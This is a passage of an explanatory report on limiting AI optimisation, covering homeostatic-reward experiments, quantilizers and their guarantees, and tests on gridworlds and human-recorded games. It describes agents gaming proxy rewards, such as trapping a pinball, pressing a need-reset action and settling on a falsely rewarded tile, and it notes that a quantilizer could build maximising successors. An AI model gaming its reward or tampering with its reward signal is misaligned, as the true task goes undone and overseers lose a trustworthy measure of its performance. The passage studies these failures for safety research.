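This caps the total reward, because the gains and losses over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which can't be more than 0.75. Suppose an agent brings all three needs down to zero and then lets each rise to 0.1. Its drive rises by 0.03, so it loses 0.03 in reward. It gets the same amount back when it relieves the needs again, so repeating the cycle doesn't increase its total reward.

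The main task, DoorKey, was a small grid in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions, on top of the reward for relieving needs. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve DoorKey reliably, compared with only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the figures were 20 of 20 without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

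Resetting gave the agents less reward than solving the task would have. An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, with the reset available, an agent could get at least 1.46 on every one by pressing reset once or twice and then solving the task. The trained DoorKey agents got about 0.7, which is nearly all the reward available without reaching the goal but much less than they could have got by reaching it.

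The agents hadn't really learned to exploit the reset either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than a fully random agent would. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Nearly all of them reached the goal at some point in training, but most never learned to do it again.

Metoyer's explanation is that random behaviour already collected most of the capped reward. An agent choosing uniformly at random among the seven available actions would press reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which would keep its needs low throughout. The frequent small rewards for resetting may then have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

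Putting a price on each reset solved the problem, as the following results from DoorKey show.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed with a reset penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best possible policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Deterring the learners took a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, so a designer who calculated the smallest penalty that would deter a perfect agent might set it too low for a real one.

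When agents couldn't tamper with the bounded homeostatic reward, adding it to the task reward raised the number of runs that solved DoorKey from 11 of 20 to all 20. With the free reset available, agents did worse with the homeostatic reward than without it.

Even without the reset, many of the DoorKey agents kept picking up the key and dropping it when needs grew quickly, because each pick-up relieved one need. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This was a poor strategy because the other two needs stayed high. In a test at a still faster growth rate, agents that did this lost reward overall. In KeyCorridor, agents developed the habit early in training but later stopped.

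Metoyer's agents failed by doing too little, which is almost the reverse of the paperclip case, where Bostrom's agent does far too much for a goal it has practically met. A cap on the reward limits what an agent can gain by ignoring the task, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns to do the task.

The results come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards random behaviour during training, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents acted almost at random. The agents could always reach the reset, but real systems may protect their rewards better. The check on what the best policy could earn assumed a full view of the grid, whereas the agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch.

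Metoyer wonders whether something similar could happen when developers train language models with both a score that the model can partly award itself and a rare reward for success, but has no evidence on this. The closest comparison Metoyer knows of is a 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao, who tested language-model agents on text versions of some older gridworld safety tests. Reinforcement learning locked those agents into strategies that earned reward quickly, before they had discovered safer ones. In at least one of those tests, though, the exploit did earn a higher reward, so the agents there were learning the behavior that their reward favored.

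## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A target doesn't determine which acceptable option an agent will choose. In a research agenda on AI safety, Taylor et al. (2016) imagine asking a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and a satisficer would adopt that plan because it meets the target. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on AI systems that limit how hard they optimize, adds that at many steps a program can take the top-ranked option just as easily as a random good one.

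In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described a rule that does settle how the agent chooses. The full paper appeared in 2016 in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the papers of an AAAI workshop. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the higher-scoring actions, in proportion to how often some trusted source would take them. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the proposal, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The score directs it towards useful results, and the trusted source keeps it close to ordinary methods.

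### From a ranking to a random draw

The base distribution is the probability that the trusted source would take each action. In the example of the thousand sales plans, the source is the salesperson's own habits, and each plan has a base probability of 0.1%. The designer also chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1.

The agent ranks the actions by proxy score and collects them from the top down until their total base probability reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The agent then draws one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the base probability counted for each.

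Suppose a salesperson has four ways of working, and q is 0.4.

| Way of working | Score | Base probability | Part within the top 0.4 | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promises | 200 | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Discounts | 80 | 15% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Visiting new customers | 60 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Calling old customers | 40 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column is the one before it divided by 0.4.

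The fraction q is a share of base probability, not a share of the top score or of the number of actions. In this example, an agent that accepted any action scoring at least half the maximum would accept only false promises. Dividing an action into variants doesn't change its total chance of selection. A salesperson could make false promises by phone, by email or in person, but if these variants still have a combined base probability of 5%, their combined chance of selection stays at 12.5%.

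With q = 1, the agent keeps every action at its base probability, so it imitates the trusted source. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, except that it never chooses an action with a base probability of zero, however high the score.

### Why hidden cost can't grow by more than 1/q

Taylor's argument treats the overstatement in an action's score as a hidden cost. If a plan scores 200 and is worth −1,000, its hidden cost is 1,200. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) for its hidden cost. The quantilizer divides base probabilities by q or leaves actions out, so for every action

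Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

In the table above, false promises and discounts become exactly 2.5 times as likely as before, which is 1/0.4, and the other two ways of working fall below that limit. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. The sum on the right, k, is the average hidden cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most k/q. According to MIRI's summary, choosing from the top 10% of actions has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

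The designer doesn't need to know which actions cause hidden harm, or why. The sales director's random check of ordinary plans is some guide to what a quantilizer would do, though not a maximiser, because a quantilizer can't choose any plan much more often than people ordinarily do.

The derivation requires that hidden cost never be negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the result to actions that may be better than their scores by up to some amount b. The expected hidden cost is then at most

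k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 12, q = 0.5 and b = 10, the limit rises from 24 to 34. If b has no upper bound, the guarantee no longer holds.

The bound also helps with Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might hand its work to a maximiser. According to MIRI's summary, such delegation isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. Suppose ordinary people would hand a job to an unrestricted maximiser once in 100,000 decisions. A satisficer might do it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in 1,000. The same reasoning applies to methods that nobody thought to forbid, such as MIRI's example of reducing cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. However well that scores, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it if people almost never would.

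### The thousand plans again

Ten of the thousand sales plans have a hidden cost of 1,200 each and the rest have none, so the base distribution's average hidden cost is 12. The table shows what happens as q falls.

| q | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 12 | 38.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.5 | 24 | 52.5 |
| 0.47 | 78.1 | 25.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 34.6 |
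| 0.1 | 104.6 | 120 | −15.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1,200 | −1,000 |

The hidden cost equals the limit of 12/q in every row because all the gaming plans rank at the top, so each becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. If some of them had middling scores, the hidden cost would be below the limit.

Halving q doubles the limit on hidden harm, so it helps only if the average score rises by more than the limit does. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 adds 26 points of score and 12 of hidden harm. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds only about 15 points of score and 24 of hidden harm. The best value of q is 0.47, where the average true value is 14 points higher than with pure imitation. At 0.1, the quantilizer does much worse than the salesperson would have done out of habit. The guarantee allows this because it only limits harm relative to ordinary behaviour and doesn't promise an improvement.

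These true values match those in the earlier table for a satisficer who searches at random. That satisficer is equally likely to choose any plan that reaches the target, so it is a quantilizer whose q is the share of plans that qualify. A target of 50 corresponds to q = 0.5, and a target of 90 to q = 0.1. MIRI's summary calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing, but this is only true of satisficers who search at random. A satisficer who sees every plan at once and takes the best, or takes the one that needs the fewest hours, does not have a quantilizer's guarantee.

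With a fixed target, the optimisation pressure depends on how easy the target is to reach, while a fixed q limits the pressure directly. Suppose a recession halves the score and true value of every ordinary plan but leaves the gaming plans unchanged. No ordinary plan now scores more than 49, so a salesperson with a target of 50 searches until they find a gaming plan, and the average true value is −1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 still draws from the top half of the list, and its average true value falls to about 16.

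*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a study of agents whose reward signal is sometimes false, combines the two ideas in an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, from all options above a reward threshold. In one of its examples, a robot gets falsely high rewards in the shower. If many other places also give high rewards, a robot that picks at random from all the high-reward places will rarely choose the shower.

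That version has its own guarantee. Suppose 200 places have an observed reward of at least 0.8, and no more than ten of the observations are false. Even if the ten places with false observations are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least 0.8 × 190/200, or 0.76. If only 20 places have an observed reward of at least 0.95, the guaranteed average for those places is 0.475, because half of the observations might be false. This calculation assumes that the true reward is never below zero where the observation is false, so it would not help with sales plans that are worth −1,000.

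### Why not just pick one good plan?

Taylor also proved that no rule for choosing actions has a better worst case than a quantilizer with the right q. The proof assumes that the designer knows the scores and the base distribution, but knows only two things about hidden cost, that it is never negative and that it averages no more than k over the base distribution. A rule's worst case is the average true value it would produce if the hidden costs fell on the most damaging actions those two facts allow.

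In symbols, let U(a) be the score of an action and S any rule for choosing, and let E mean the average under the rule written after it. Then

max over S of [min over c of E_S(U − c)] = max over q of [E_Q(U) − k/q].

The proof starts with an action of base probability D(a), which can have a hidden cost as high as k/D(a) without raising the base average above k. A rule that makes this action r times as likely as the base distribution does could therefore have an expected hidden cost as high as r × k. So a rule that keeps its worst-case expected hidden cost down to k/q can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer has the highest average score of the rules within this cap, because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out.

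The first step shows why the draw has to be random. Suppose the salesperson always follows one particular plan that scores 60. This plan happens to be honest in the example, but a director who knows only that the average hidden cost is 12 can't be sure of that. In the worst case, all 12,000 points of hidden cost across the thousand plans could be in this one, giving it a true value of −11,940. Drawing at random from the top 500 plans limits the expected hidden cost to 24, however the cost is spread among the plans.

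Carey considers rules that maximise a weighted sum of the score and a preference for ordinary behaviour. These rules still put no limit on the worst case when they pick a single action from a continuous range, such as the possible angles of a robot's joint, because each exact action has a base probability of zero.

The worst case is a very pessimistic standard because it assumes an enemy who sees the salesperson's rule and then decides where to put the hidden costs. *Mild optimization* describes quantilizing as the right response to such an enemy, but the salesperson doesn't face one. Quantilizing is useful here because the salesperson doesn't know where the hidden costs are, and someone who knows more can do better. A director who had checked the plan scoring 60 and found no hidden costs should prefer it to a lottery that averages 52.5.

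Goodhart's law suggests that the very highest scores are the most suspect, and several readers of explanations of quantilizers have asked why the agent doesn't discard them. In the example with a thousand plans, discarding the top 1% and drawing from the next 49% would remove every gaming plan and give an average true value of 74. Under Taylor's assumptions, this would be a mistake. Hidden costs could be anywhere, so dropping the top scores would lower the average score and make each remaining plan slightly more likely to be chosen, without reducing the worst case. If the designer assumes that scores become less reliable as they rise, cutting off the top can be the best policy, but the designer has to know where to cut. Discarding only the top 0.5% would leave half of the gaming plans in place.

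Some research funders use a human version of a quantilizer. Reviewers decide which grant applications are good enough, and a lottery picks winners from those that pass. If a share q of applications passes, each of those is 1/q times as likely to win as in a lottery open to everyone. Once an application is sure to pass, the applicant gains nothing by making it look better. But the quantilizer's guarantee applies only partly, because applicants write for the reviewers. If they all learn to exaggerate enough to pass, the average overstatement across applications rises, and the limit on hidden harm rises with it.

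### Whose behaviour should the agent copy?

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI's summary suggests using human behaviour as the base, with each action weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. In Carey's version, people demonstrate the task, and the agent ranks their attempts by proxy score and learns to imitate the top fraction. In practice, the agent has only a sample of what people do and imitates it imperfectly, so the limit of k/q holds only approximately.

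Another approach is to train a model to imitate people, draw many actions from it, and choose at random among the best-scoring ones. With q = 0.01, the agent would need about 100 draws for each action that qualifies. Best-of-n is a similar method that keeps only the highest-scoring of n draws.

A model of human behaviour can be too accurate to serve as a good base distribution. If it predicts with near certainty what one person will do in a given situation, almost all the probability is on that action, and a quantilizer will choose it at any reasonable q. To improve on ordinary behaviour, the quantilizer needs a range of actions to choose from. These could come from the attempts of many different people, though a larger group may also include more people who cheat. Human behaviour is a reasonable base because people rarely do catastrophic things in ordinary work. This doesn't depend on their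 being honest, but any gaming they already do counts towards k.

Designers can reduce k by removing bad behaviour from the records before the agent learns from them. If the sales director found and deleted half of the gaming plans, the limit on hidden cost would fall by about half at every value of q. Doubling q would lower the limit by about as much, but the agent would have to accept lower scores.

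### Setting q without knowing the hidden cost

A designer can calculate the average score at each q from the scores and base probabilities, but k is unknown. Given a guess at k, the designer can choose the q with the highest guaranteed true value, which is the average score minus k/q. For the thousand plans, this gives the following results.

| Assumed average hidden cost (k) | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
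|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 79.6 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 52.6 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 23.4 |
| 102 | 1 | −51.5 |

In the last row, even imitation has a negative guarantee. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should do nothing.

Underestimating k loses more true value here than overestimating it. A director who assumes k = 3 when it is really 12 loses about 18 points, compared with about 8 for one who assumes 12 when it is really 3. So it makes sense to err towards a larger q.

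An audit can help with the guess. Suppose the director examines 300 quarters of ordinary work and finds no gaming. If gaming took place in at least 1% of quarters, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%, so the director can be fairly confident that gaming is rarer than that. But a clean audit provides no evidence about how bad each case would be. To conclude that k is at most 12, the director must also assume that no case of gaming hides more than 1,200 points.

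An agent should be able to optimise a proxy harder when it knows more about how the proxy relates to true value. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* derives the degree of optimisation from how closely the proxy is known to track true value, instead of setting q by hand. In its toy example, the agent optimises more as its information about the proxy improves. This makes the choice less arbitrary, though the designer still has to specify how good that information is.

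A designer who mainly fears a catastrophe can choose q based on the probability of catastrophe they will accept. *Recursive Quantilizers II* gives the simple version of the bound. If the base distribution leads to catastrophe with probability below p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. For example, if p is one in a million and the designer will accept a one-in-10,000 chance, q must be at least 0.01. The designer doesn't need to estimate how bad the catastrophe would be, but does need to estimate the probability of a very rare event.

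Lowering q gradually while watching the results is less reliable. At q = 0.5, one draw in 50 is a gaming plan, so a director who tries it for 20 quarters has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. The results would then average about 74, nearly twice what habit really produces, and the director might well lower q further.

The task also limits the choice of q. Taylor et al. regard this as the main problem with quantilizers, because a random action from the top 1% has to be likely to solve the task and a random action from the whole base distribution has to be safe. If only one ordinary attempt in 1,000 would succeed, q has to be about 0.001 for the agent to succeed reliably, and the expected hidden cost could then be 1,000 times that of ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people already do well some of the time and almost never do disastrously.

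## When does quantilization fail, and what did the tests find?

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most k/q, where k is the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour. That limit covers a single decision and assumes that actions can't be much better than their scores. It is also of little use if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous.

### When the proxy misses something good

Scores often leave out benefits as well as harms. The drug company that switched from bonuses to commissions believed that doctor visits paid off in the long run, but the visits added almost nothing to the month's orders. A quantilizer that ranked working days by orders would drop many of the days spent with doctors.

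Unseen benefits can also hide unseen harms by offsetting them in the average. Suppose the 500 lowest-scoring of the thousand sales plans are each worth 1,000 points more than their scores, and the 500 highest-scoring are each worth 1,024 points less. The average overstatement across all the plans is only 12. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws only from the top half, so its average overstatement is 1,024, far above the 24 given by the formula k/q.

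Carey worked out which rule has the best worst case when this can happen. Suppose the proxy can understate value without limit but can't overstate it by more than c. A maximiser is then guaranteed a value of at least the top score minus c, and an imitator at least the average ordinary score minus k. No rule can guarantee more than the higher of these two amounts. The table applies this to the thousand plans, which have an average score of 50.5 and a k of 12.

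| Largest possible overstatement (c) | Maximiser's guarantee | Imitator's guarantee | Guarantee with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 38.5 | −23.5 |
| 1,200 | −1,000 | 38.5 | −1,123.5 |

The quantilizer comes last in both rows. It picks lower-scoring plans than the maximiser does, and it loses the protection of imitation because the plans it discards may be the ones with hidden benefits.

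If the proxy can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitating people has any guarantee. Every other rule takes some actions more often than people do and others less often. The actions it takes more often could be harmful, and equally large benefits from the actions it takes less often could offset that harm in the average outcome of human behavior.

In *When to use quantilization*, a plain-language account of these results, Carey accepts that designers should assume errors can be unlimited when an AI acts on its own across every kind of task, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. Designers would then have to rely on imitating human reasoning, which could make that reasoning faster but not better.

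Taylor's assumption may suit narrower tasks, but only if the teacher puts everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, and the agent doesn't cut back on anything that brings enormous unseen benefits. The task should need only a modest improvement on what people do. Scores must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey left open whether any important task meets all these conditions.

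### When ordinary behaviour is already dangerous

If one ordinary action in 1,000 is a disaster that happens to score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose a disaster one time in ten. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. There, even rare mistakes can make k so large that a limit of k/q gives little protection.

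A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the true reward can depend heavily on where the proxy's errors are. It compares two proxies for the same set of possible outputs, both with a largest error of 0.9. The base distribution has an average true reward of about 0.31. One of the methods can shift the base probabilities only up to a fixed limit. With the first proxy, this method raises the true reward to about 0.60. With the second, which badly overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base, the true reward falls to about 0.04 while the proxy reward rises to 0.87. Like quantilization, the method relies on staying close to ordinary behaviour for protection, though it isn't a quantilizer.

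A defender of quantilizers can fairly reply that Taylor's guarantee is only relative to ordinary behaviour. If people already accept the risk in some job, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 at most doubles it. But the guarantee does not help someone who wants an agent to be safer than the people it learned from.

### When one decision leads to another

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any one action ten times as likely as usual. If it makes ten separate choices, it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely.

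Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and ordinary salespeople would take each step one time in ten, so they would complete the fraud by chance once in ten billion attempts. If each step also has the highest score at its stage, the quantilizer completes the fraud every time. No single step is unusual, so a check on individual actions would find nothing wrong.

The problem is less serious when harms add up. If each of ten sales calls does its own hidden harm, unaffected by the others, the total harm is still at most 1/q times the ordinary total. The factor of ten billion matters only when the harm depends on a combination of choices.

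One solution is to quantilize once, over complete plans. With q = 0.1, the fraud would be at most ten times as likely as usual, so its probability would be at most one in a billion. But the agent gains much less. Suppose the scores for each of ten independent decisions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Choosing from the top tenth at every decision raises the total score by about 175 points on average, while choosing from the top tenth of complete plans raises it by only about 55.

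Choosing at random among complete plans can also fail if every plan is equally likely to be chosen. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a case where many routes lead to a single place with a falsely high reward. Most of the high-scoring plans could then lead to that place, so choosing one at random would hardly help. Weighting plans by how often people follow them avoids this if people rarely go there. The paper's own solution is to choose among plans that get their rewards from different places, but it describes this procedure as too demanding to use in practice.

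*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completed a more workable method called quantilal control. It treats the task as a set of situations, or states, each with a visible reward and a possible hidden penalty. The method compares the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, with a trusted reference policy. It discourages the agent from spending far more time in any state than the reference policy would, rather than limiting how often the agent takes each action.

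Let Z(s) be the share of time the agent's policy spends in state s, with earlier periods counting for more. Let Z₀(s) be the share for the reference policy, and η the reference policy's average hidden penalty. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

average reward − η × the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s).

Suppose ordinary salespeople spend 5% of their time negotiating discounts, and a new policy would spend 15%. The ratio for that state is 3. If it's the largest ratio and η is 12, the worst-case hidden penalty is 3 × 12 = 36, because all of the penalty might come from negotiating discounts.

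Kosoy proved that such a policy always exists and that its guarantee is at least as good as the reference policy's. If the importance of future periods shrinks at a constant rate, the policy needs to consider only the current state. Unlike an ordinary maximiser, it may have to choose at random. A computer can find it exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary optimisation in this setting also takes polynomial time, so the extra caution doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder.

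Quantilal control assumes a finite number of states and a correct model of how actions lead from one state to another. It also attaches hidden penalties to states, so it would catch the ten-step fraud only if some state recorded that the earlier steps had happened. A designer could make every state include the full history, but the number of states would soon become enormous, and most of them would be too rare in ordinary work for anyone to estimate their frequency.

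*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers some support for comparing states and not just actions. Its method penalises an agent when the states and actions it visits differ too much from those of a base policy. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that this can achieve a higher true reward than the base policy does. The method is related to quantilal control but not identical to it, so the result doesn't directly test quantilizers.

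One suggestion from forum discussion is to quantilize over short stretches and judge each by how the user rates the result. In chess, the agent would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone, then repeat the process from there. Because the agent isn't following a long-term plan, it has less opportunity to reach a bad outcome through a series of ordinary-looking steps. But this approach depends heavily on the user's ratings, and strong chess programs often win with moves that people misjudge.

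### When there are vastly many strategies

One forum critic considers quantilizers a failure because, in a vast space of strategies, even a random pick from the top fraction q may be extreme. The critic argues that a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can only choose strategies it can describe in n bits. A q of about one in a million corresponds to 20 bits.

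In a long list of randomly generated strategies, about one in a million is good enough for the quantilizer, so the first good one should appear within the first few million entries. Its position can be written in about 20 bits. An optimiser that can specify this position, plus a short instruction for generating the list, can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

Conversely, if short descriptions are more likely than long ones, the best 20-bit strategy makes up at least a certain share of all random strategies, so a quantilizer with a q below that share does at least as well as the optimiser. The critic adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and weren't satisfied with that.

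The argument is weaker for the larger values of q that designers might want. Both directions allow some extra bits for things like the instruction for generating the list. For q = 0.01, n is less than 7, and the number of extra bits could easily be larger than that. The comparison is also between scores, and two agents can have equally high scores while doing very different amounts of harm.

Using human behaviour as the base distribution changes the argument much more. A short program that maximises the score is fairly common among random programs simply because it is short, but how common it is among human actions depends on how often people produce it. The 1/q limit then applies however high it scores. The critic's point is still a good reason not to use random programs or random strings of actions as the base.

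### What kind of agent would a quantilizer build?

If an agent can improve its own program or build other agents, its designers will want its successors to be as cautious as it is. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers would meet this requirement, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing. It ranks possible successors by proxy score, like any other option, and a successor that maximises the score will often rank near the top.

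The base distribution gives some protection against building a maximiser or delegating work to one, but only in jobs where people rarely build maximisers. Suppose the agent's task is to design AI software, and the highest-scoring tenth of human designs are all maximisers. With q = 0.1, the agent chooses only from that tenth, so it will build a maximiser every time.

Even a successor that quantilizes can weaken the guarantee if it uses its predecessor's behaviour as its baseline. If each generation samples from the top tenth of the previous one's behaviour, the third samples from the top thousandth of the original human behaviour, so a q of 0.1 has become 0.001. Designers could avoid this by requiring every generation to use the original human records, but nothing in the first agent's goal would lead it to keep that rule.

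Demski and Garrabrant note that existing mathematical results on how agents can trust their future selves cover only limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers. No comparable result shows that a quantilizer's successors will remain quantilizers.

### Learning what people would do

Training a model to imitate people is one way to get a base distribution, but it also creates problems. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a generative model, which produces new text resembling the text it learned from. The designer asks the model how a good person would carry out a task, then uses best-of-n to choose among its answers.

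Drawing a single answer from the model is roughly as safe as asking a good person, but no more useful. The model could also return the plan of someone who isn't good but thinks they are. For problems that few people could solve, such as some in quantum chemistry, the designer must either ask for an exceptionally capable person or draw many more answers. Either choice moves the results away from the ordinary behaviour that seemed safe. With enough draws, the model might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

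Extra draws are also an inefficient way to improve the answers. Each doubling of the number of draws adds only one bit of selection, so 1,000 draws amount to halving the range of options about ten times. According to the post, developers would probably get more from training a larger model for longer.

One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from imitation, not to make generative models safer. The commenter limits this to cases where the training data is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. Comparing quantilizers with those agents seems right, and the commenter agrees that unsafe training data is a bigger problem than the filtering. To reduce computation, the commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered answers, so that users wouldn't need to sample repeatedly.

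Another commenter points out that if the training records already include scores, the designer can quantilize simply by asking the model for behaviour that would score in the top 5%. The commenter would also feed the model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for good work gradually improves. But if each round kept the top 5% of the last, three rounds would amount to choosing the top 1 in 8,000 of the original behaviour. The post's author also thinks such gradual improvement could lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

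According to MIRI's summary, Taylor suggested "targeted-impact" quantilization as a way to get more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional rise in cost. The agent must have a low impact in some restricted domain, but not necessarily overall. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* asked readers to explain how this would produce a different agent, because its author couldn't see how.

A base distribution learned from people may also leave out what makes them successful. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a person and an AI who can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but in different ways. The AI trains a model to imitate how the person fills in the grid. Because the AI can't follow the person's method, the model usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer that draws from this model is therefore unlikely to find a solution, even though the AI could have solved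 the puzzle directly.

In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one participant replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### A grid with one false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains the earlier of two published sets of experiments. Tom Everitt and colleagues placed agents on a grid of 25 tiles, where an agent could move to a neighbouring tile or stay where it was. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each.

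The quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked a tile at random from those whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. The researchers compared it with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions lead to the most reward. The first nearly always took the action that looked best, and the second, called softmax, was more likely to take an action the better it looked. Each agent did 100 runs of a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step.

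| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the false tile. Its observed reward of about 0.92 was close to the quantilizers' in most cases, but its true reward was almost zero. The quantilizers did much better when there were several goal tiles.

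All three thresholds should have given the same results, because each allows the goal tiles and the false tile but no empty ones. Choosing among those tiles with equal probability would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The last two columns roughly match these averages. With one goal tile, the agents with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 scored far below the expected average, by more than chance can explain, and the paper gives no reason.

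Results also vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With two goal tiles, a fair draw leaves the agent on the false tile in one run out of three, and it then earns nothing for the rest of that run.

The poor results for softmax show that it matters which choice the agent randomises. If many actions lead to a false reward and only one leads to a true reward, an agent that picks actions at random will usually reach the false one. A quantilizer that picks at random between the two rewards will choose the true one half the time.

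The paper also proves that if 0.1% of states have false rewards, a quantilizing agent loses at most about 6% of the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that high rewards are common, which they weren't on this grid. The agent also had no human behaviour to draw from, so the experiment tested only the benefit of choosing at random, not the quality of a human base distribution.

### Three games with human players

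Carey (2019) used recordings of people playing three computer games. In each game, the agents received a proxy score that differed from the true one.

| Game | Recorded attempts | Proxy | True aim | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell |
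| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The proxies are plausible. In the human attempts at Hopper, for example, leaning forward was associated with better performance. The pinball trick of keeping the ball between the bumpers earns points indefinitely, and Carey's true score subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent there.

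Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to copy the attempts whose proxy scores were in the top fraction q. The reported results cover q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the attempts and with an agent that learned to maximise the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true score in all three games, although the theory did not guarantee this in any of them. Plain imitation also avoids exploiting the proxy as the maximisers did, so it is a more useful baseline. The quantilizers clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and larger values of q made little difference there. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

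The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is too generous, since imitation was one of the baselines.

Video Pinball should have been the best case for quantilization because it was the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. Trapping the ball can make an attempt's true score lower than its proxy score, but never higher. However, the proxy score did not clearly rise as q fell. The pinball quantilizers apparently failed to reproduce what made the best attempts score well, so their results are little guide to what a successful quantilizer would do. In Mountain Car, the proxy score did rise as q fell, but the true score was lower than with imitation. That looks more like a real case of Goodhart's law under mild pressure.

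The number of recordings may explain some of this. With q = 0.01, the network had about 38 attempts to copy in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Each attempt contains many separate moves, but four games of pinball are still few examples for learning to play well.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents some crude forms of gaming, but weak evidence that quantilizing adds much to simple imitation. A better test would use far more recordings, include a known amount of human cheating, and first check that the network can reproduce the attempts it is supposed to copy. Few direct tests, if any, seem to have followed Carey's. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

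## How is optimisation against a reward score limited in AI systems today?

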